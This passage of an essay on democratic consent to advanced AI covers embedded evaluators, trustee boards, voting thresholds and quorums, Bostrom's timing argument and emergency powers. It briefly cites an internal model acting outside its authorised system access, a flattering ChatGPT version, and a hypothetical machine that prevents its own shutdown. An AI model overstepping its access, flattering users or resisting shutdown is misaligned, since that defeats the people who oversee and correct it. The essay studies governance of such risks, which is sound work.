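They conceded other points. The third draft moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights onto a list of risks that companies could choose whether to assess. The final code requires companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that AI companies had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants had much less chance to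 speak. The companies' greater access could explain the change, although the experts might also have sincerely thought that a safety code should concentrate on catastrophes.

Meta then refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The experts could do nothing about it, but the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. The experts didn't need the power to punish anyone, because elected lawmakers had already given it to the Commission. This arrangement comes closer than any of the companies' to the division of work that Tucker recommends. Its main limit is that the lawmakers answer only to Europeans.

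### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Six days later, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what would make such a promise credible. They wrote that evaluators should have full control over what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Each company should also use several evaluator organisations and let them reveal where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

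Anthropic started fairly quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access and would publish its assessments. It also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. That looks like the kind of significant business that the Forum's letter rules out. Anthropic sets a looser test, asking that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it.

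OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. It also observes that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Altman's promise shrank within ten weeks, which makes it a poor foundation for trusteeship, though OpenAI could still widen access after the pilot.

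These evaluators couldn't stop a release even with perfect access, so they are more like witnesses than trustees. They could still make the trustees' job possible, because a part-time trustee with no staff inside the laboratory otherwise depends on the company for nearly all their information about it.

### What nobody outside can see

Much of the information needed to judge these bodies is private. Shortly before the share filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, reported that Anthropic's Trust could block important decisions under rules the company had not disclosed. loops wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trustees can appoint. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

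Elected politicians can have trouble getting answers too. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. One question was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the part of the computer system it was authorised to use. A single legislator can't compel a reply, but METR might be able to find the number and report it, if it has as much access as an employee and is free to publish.

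The public also can't learn much from the fact that a board has never blocked anything. Suppose that a loyal board would block one release in 20 and a captured board would block none. The chance that a loyal board approves ten releases in a row is

0.95¹⁰ = 60%.

An observer who initially thought the board was equally likely to be loyal or captured should still see a 37% chance that it is loyal after ten approvals. Even that may be too low, because executives who expect a refusal may never propose the release, so a strong board could have as few vetoes on its record as a useless one.

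Trustees could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing, after a delay, what the company asked them, what they advised and whether the company followed the advice. The Bank of England already publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. An AI company might have to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it could still report that its trustees objected to a release.

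### A record that would vindicate the trustees

A single well-documented refusal would greatly strengthen the trustee view. The Trust or OpenAI's safety committee would have to stop or delay a model that the chief executive wanted to release, at a cost of billions of dollars, and publish its reasons. The company would have to obey, and the trustees responsible would have to keep their posts. Outside evaluators with the same evidence should be able to confirm that the danger justified the delay, since a board can also be too cautious.

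One refusal might be luck or done for show, so defenders of trusteeship should want to see refusals at several companies over a number of years. They should also want to see a case in which someone outside the company removed trustees who had neglected their duty. The British regulator's defeat in court over Diane Blood was good evidence for trusteeship because it showed that a court could correct the trustees.

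A bad record would be just as easy to recognise. The trustees might say nothing when the company released a model that evaluators had reported as crossing the company's own danger threshold. Or they might object for a clearly stated safety reason and be forced out by staff and investors within a week, as OpenAI directors were in 2023, though for other reasons. If either became the usual outcome, defenders could no longer say that the trustees were protecting people who take no part.

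## Whether irreversible decisions need more than silence

The power to correct decision-makers is much less useful when nobody can undo what they decided. Diane Blood's court victory over Britain's embryo regulator helped her because a clinic still had her husband's sperm in a freezer. If the clinic had thrown the sperm away when the regulator refused her, the judges could have criticised the regulator but not given her a chance of a child.

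Most democracies put up with low participation partly because the losers can try again. Fewer than half of eligible Americans voted in the congressional elections of 2022, but anyone who disliked the result, including people who had stayed at home, could vote two years later. Suppose a low turnout produces a bad law, and elections every four years each have a 60% chance of removing it. The law will last for an average of

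4 / 0.6 = 6.7 years.

If nobody can ever remove it, people have to live with it for the rest of their lives.

Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, apply this reasoning to votes that change a constitution. Voters can reverse an ordinary policy at the next election, but constitutional changes are meant to last, and they bind later generations who had no vote. Qvortrup and Trueblood borrow a question from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asked what a court that splits five to four offers the losing side. People who lose an election can try again at the next one. Qvortrup and Trueblood think that a lasting decision should have to meet a higher threshold.

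Dai and colleagues argue that consent to AI is an ongoing process because the public must be able to revoke it. If a decision can't be reversed, people can refuse only before it is made.

### What people could undo

Decisions about AI differ greatly in how easily people could reverse them.

| Decision | How people could undo it | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a chatbot answers | The company restores the old version | Harm to users who had already followed bad advice |
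| Publishing a model's weights | Governments can restrict its use, but nobody can recall every copy | Copies on private computers |
| Building a system that people cannot control | Perhaps they couldn't | Perhaps everything the system does |

Ordinary complaints were enough to make OpenAI withdraw its flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, and a special vote before the change would have been excessive.

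A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. A government that then discovered a dangerous ability in the model would have no way to withdraw it. Permanence also has advantages, since no company can take a published model away from a hospital that relies on it.

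Experts disagree about how likely anyone is to build a system that people can't control, so the public would be deciding whether to risk an irreversible outcome. There may also be no single moment to ask it. Rost describes legislatures that see a superintelligent system govern one subject well and then hand it another, each time by an ordinary lawful vote. Any one of those votes would be easy to repeal, but after twenty, the legislature might no longer have the staff or the knowledge to govern without the system.

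### Supermajorities and repeated votes

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to approve a change. Montenegro needed 55% of the vote to become independent in 2006 and got 55.5%. In 2005, 57% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but it failed because the province required 60%.

One argument for such rules is that a large majority is less likely to be mistaken. Suppose it is ten times as bad to approve a dangerous system as to refuse a safe one. Voters should then approve a system only if they are at least 10/11, or 91%, sure that it is safe. But if 101 people are each right 60% of the time, make independent mistakes and start with even odds, a vote of 54 to 47 already makes the odds

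(0.6 / 0.4)⁷ = 17 to 1

that the majority is right. With millions of voters, 50.1% would be practically conclusive. Nobody believes that, because real voters read the same articles and make the same mistakes. A supermajority is only a partial remedy, since a false claim that fools half the public could fool 70% of it.

The better argument is about fairness to the losers, who won't get another chance. Supporters of an irreversible decision can lose repeatedly and need to win only once. If a bad proposal has a 30% chance of passing each time, and its supporters can put it to five independent votes, the chance that it eventually passes is

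1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

A rule can reduce this advantage by requiring two approvals in a row. Sweden changes its constitution this way, with a general election between the two votes in parliament. A bad proposal has only a 9% chance of passing both votes, though a good one with an 80% chance in each vote would pass both only 64% of the time. The interval also allows new evidence to arrive. The rule needs to require a second vote after a yes, not only after a no. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice in 2001. Their government asked them again in 2002 and they approved it, but there was no third vote to confirm that approval.

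Any supermajority rule also has to specify what happens if neither side reaches the threshold. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, show that a voting rule can do at most two of three things: let a minority block a decision, treat both options alike, and avoid ties when one option has more votes. Simple majority rule gives no minority a veto. An ordinary supermajority rule favours one option, which wins unless the other reaches the threshold. A rule that required 60% for either option would treat them alike, but a vote of 55 to 45 would leave the question undecided. If nobody decides about superintelligence, companies will carry on building it.

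Choosing the default is therefore a large part of the decision. Companies are currently free to build superintelligence, but it doesn't exist, so supporters and opponents of a ban can both claim to be defending the status quo. A two-thirds requirement would protect the companies' freedom if it applied to a ban, and would protect everyone else from the risk if it applied to building. Goodin and List say that a rule's bias needs its own justification, and give the presumption of innocence as an example of a bias most people accept. Courts make it hard to convict because a wrongful conviction seems worse than a wrongful acquittal. By the same reasoning, the default for AI should depend on which mistake would be worse and harder to correct.

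### How a turnout quorum can backfire

A turnout quorum makes a vote invalid unless enough people take part. It can reward opponents for staying at home, even though it seems like an obvious way to stop a few people from deciding for everyone.

Suppose there are 100 voters and a quorum of 50. If 30 vote for a proposal and 22 against, turnout is 52 and the proposal passes. If three of the opponents stay at home, turnout is 49 and it fails, although nobody has changed their mind. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body of constitutional lawyers, gives a more extreme example in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). If 48% of voters favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% don't intend to vote, the 5% can defeat it by not voting either.

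A boycott can also go wrong. Suppose 40 of the 100 support a proposal and 45 oppose it, but 30 of the opponents stay at home to try to defeat the quorum. Turnout is 55, and the proposal passes by 40 to 15 although more people oppose it than support it. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* warns that quorums may create a bias against the status quo as well as help minorities. It adds that quorums endanger the secrecy of the ballot. If most opponents stay at home, anyone seen at a polling station is probably a supporter.

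These effects occur in practice. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) found that turnout quorums increased abstention by more than ten percentage points in referendums held in European Union member states from 1970 to 2007.

An approval quorum, which requires a minimum share of all eligible voters to say yes, works better than a turnout quorum because opponents gain nothing by abstaining. With an approval quorum of 30, the proposal in the first example passes whether or not the five opponents vote. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, compared the rules in a laboratory with groups of nine voters. The turnout quorum led supporters of the status quo to abstain, while the approval quorum had almost no such effect. They also tested a rejection quorum, under which a proposal fails if enough people vote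 against it, even if more people vote for it. They recommend this rule for protecting minorities, who can block a change by turning up to vote against it.

An approval quorum also fits the idea that silence is not consent. If 40% of adults must approve a new AI system and 60% vote, its supporters need two thirds of the votes. The Venice Commission warns that a clear majority may feel robbed when it misses such a target, and accepts approval quorums only for exceptional constitutional questions. Deciding to build something that might permanently escape human control seems at least as serious as changing from a parliamentary to a presidential system.

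Qvortrup and Trueblood still defend turnout quorums. They point out that people don't interpret an abstention as a no, and that a boycott can show that an entire community objects, as when almost 99% of Northern Ireland's nationalists refused to vote in 1973. They also note that the Nazis removed a quorum from Germany's referendum rules. But that quorum had required half of all registered voters to endorse a constitutional change, so the example supports approval quorums.

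### Italy's referendum on assisted reproduction

A 2004 Italian law banned the use of donor sperm and eggs in fertility treatment and banned research on embryonic stem cells. Campaigners forced a referendum on four parts of the law, held on 12 and 13 June 2005. The result would count only if more than half of the electorate voted.

To keep the law, Italy's Catholic bishops told people to stay at home rather than vote no, and Pope Benedict XVI supported them. Between 78% and 89% of voters voted to overturn each part of the law, but it survived because turnout was 25.9%, too low for the result to count (Catholic News Agency, 2005).

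Nobody can tell from this result what Italians wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *With Too Few Voting, Effort to Ease Italian Fertility Law Fails* reported that analysts disagreed over whether the Church or indifference had kept turnout low, since people could go to the beach instead on a sunny June Sunday. Sarah Pozzoli, writing for openDemocracy, cited surveys suggesting that the campaign for abstention had influenced more than a third of the electorate. If a third had voted no instead of abstaining, the no side would have won by about 36% of the electorate to 23%. But if most people who stayed home didn't care, the boycott defeated a proposal that would have won a vote without a quorum, because the quorum made indifferent people's abstentions count for the bishops' side.

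The same tactic would be easy to use with AI, because so few people rank it among their main concerns. A company that wanted to defeat a limit on AI could encourage people not to vote.

The losers in Italy eventually succeeded in 2014, when the country's Constitutional Court struck down the ban on donor sperm and eggs. But a woman who was 38 at the time of the referendum was by then about 47, and for some people the reversal came too late to undo the law's effects.

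### The case against waiting

The same complaint applies to any rule that makes it hard to build advanced AI. Someone who dies of cancer during a pause has suffered from a decision they may never have accepted. If 60% of the world wanted to build a system and the rule required two thirds, the other 40% would make everyone else wait.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) details the harms of delay. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation than like someone playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes.

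In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of death is about 0.07%. That would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

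or whenever *x* is below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

Waiting may make the technology safer, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that companies should launch at a risk of 97%. He finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, except when the danger is very high and safety research is slow. But very slow progress on safety can favour launching sooner, because waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he recommends quickly reaching the ability to build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

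His figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, allows a rough estimate of when a delay is worthwhile. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people and would otherwise end those deaths immediately, a year's delay leads to about 56 million deaths in expectation. Reducing the risk by one percentage point prevents 80 million. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.7 points, for instance from 10% to 9.3%.

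The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58 he has more to gain from faster medicine than most people do, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's argument makes it hard to defend a rule that requires everyone's consent and ignores the people who would die during the wait. But it addresses what would benefit people and leaves open who may decide for them. A surgeon may not operate on a whole ward just because the average patient would live longer. People would also make different choices. If superintelligence offered 20 extra years, an 85-year-old with six years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of death below 77%. A five-year-old with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. The same decision would apply to both of them, so Bostrom's argument makes a fair way of deciding together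 more important.

### Which mistake people could correct

A needless delay and a fatal launch are both irreversible for the people they kill, but after a delay the survivors could still build the system. If the world waits five years and then learns that the system was safe, up to 310 million people who might have lived will have died, which would be a terrible loss. If the world launches a dangerous system, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

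This is a good reason to make waiting the default for a system that might escape control, though not for every AI product. It is a much better reason for a temporary delay than for a permanent ban, which could outlast its purpose, especially if the officials who enforce it come to depend on it for their jobs. Waiting also has dangers, such as an engineered pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented. Defenders of a pause should therefore say what they expect to learn during it and set a date for the next decision.

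### Children, future people and countries without a laboratory

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. They have no vote, and adults can't treat their silence as agreement, since many are too young to meet Simmons's conditions for consent. The Venice Commission accepts a minimum voting age but advises letting minors capable of judgment collect signatures for referendums about their own status. A 14-year-old could understand a good deal about a decision on superintelligence and would live with the result longer than most voters. Parents can speak for younger children, but a seriously ill parent might have a strong reason to accept a risk that the child would be better off avoiding.

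Future people can't speak, abstain or appoint anyone. Their interests favour caution more clearly than those of the living do. Someone due to be born in 2100 loses little if a cure arrives in 2035 instead of 2030, but would never live if humanity died out in 2030. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical waste* (2003) that people who want to maximise total happiness should therefore care more about the safety of technological development than its speed. His 2026 paper deliberately leaves future people out. Some philosophers defend leaving them out, because a person who never exists can't be worse off. But many living people want their grandchildren to have lives, so even a calculation that counts only the living should give some weight to the future.

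Only trustees can act for people who don't exist yet. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can investigate public bodies and make recommendations but can't block their decisions. A trustee for future people couldn't know whether they would want AI to develop quickly or slowly, but could reasonably assume they would want to exist and have choices of their own.

People in countries without a frontier laboratory can voice their views, but they can't reverse decisions about AI, even those that others could. Kenyans, for example, can only ask American legislators to repeal an American law on AI. These people may not all want caution. Landemore expects that people consulted in Western countries would show more interest in privacy and precaution, and those in Africa and India more interest in development and control over data. Someone whose nearest hospital has no cancer specialist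 may especially want faster medical progress.

Qvortrup and Trueblood suggest asking of any majority, "a majority of whom?" Switzerland requires constitutional changes to win a majority of voters and a majority of its cantons, so the big cities can't impose them alone. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly require approval from most countries with a frontier laboratory and most countries without one. Such rules need not block everything, since only nine of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015 failed because of the double majority.

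### Emergency powers that expire

Nobody can organise a worldwide vote while an AI system is attacking hospitals. One option is to let a few people act immediately, with powers that expire.

In a crisis, the Roman republic gave a dictator full authority for no more than six months, and he had to preserve the existing constitution. According to Rost, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, who could punish him if he refused to leave. Modern emergency powers have often lasted much longer. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

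The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should lapse every couple of months unless legislators renewed them, with each renewal needing a larger majority, rising to 80%. The holders of these powers would then be unable to rely on other people's silence to keep them.

Expiry works well for an order to stop something, but not for an order to build or release it. If an official halts a training run for 90 days and the fear behind the order proves groundless, the company can resume on the 91st. If a government approves an untested system for 90 days because a rival is about to launch one, the order's expiry won't remove the system from the world. Emergency powers should therefore cover only actions that somebody can undo afterwards. The end of a pause also shouldn't count as permission to launch. Otherwise, under Ackerman's top threshold,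 just over a fifth of legislators could let an irreversible project begin by refusing to renew the pause.

### Approval after the fact

Another option is to act first and let people approve or correct the decision later. Landemore defends her quick chatbot consultation partly in this way, comparing its first draft to the early constitutions that excluded women until later generations corrected them.

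This is a fair defence of a draft, such as a set of principles for chatbots, because the company can change it next year and people who were left out can criticise it in the meantime. It is a weaker defence of the constitutions themselves, because correction came too late for many of the people wronged under them. Almost nobody enslaved when the United States Constitution took effect in 1789 lived to see the country abolish slavery in 1865.

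Later approval can't justify a gamble with everyone's life, because only survivors can give it. Imagine ten worlds that each build superintelligence at a 50% risk of extinction. About five survive, and their people, cured of every disease, vote to approve the decision. Every vote is in favour because everyone on the other worlds is dead. The survivors would have approved just as enthusiastically if the risk had been 1% or 90%, so their approval doesn't show whether the risk was reasonable.

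Women could correct the early constitutions because they were still there to object, could see what the law did to them, and could pressure legislators who depended on other people's cooperation. A system that nobody can control might remove any of those conditions. Rost points out that a formal right to override a system is not enough without the practical ability to use it. For example, a parliament could vote to shut down a machine but be unable to enforce the vote because the machine can prevent its own shutdown.
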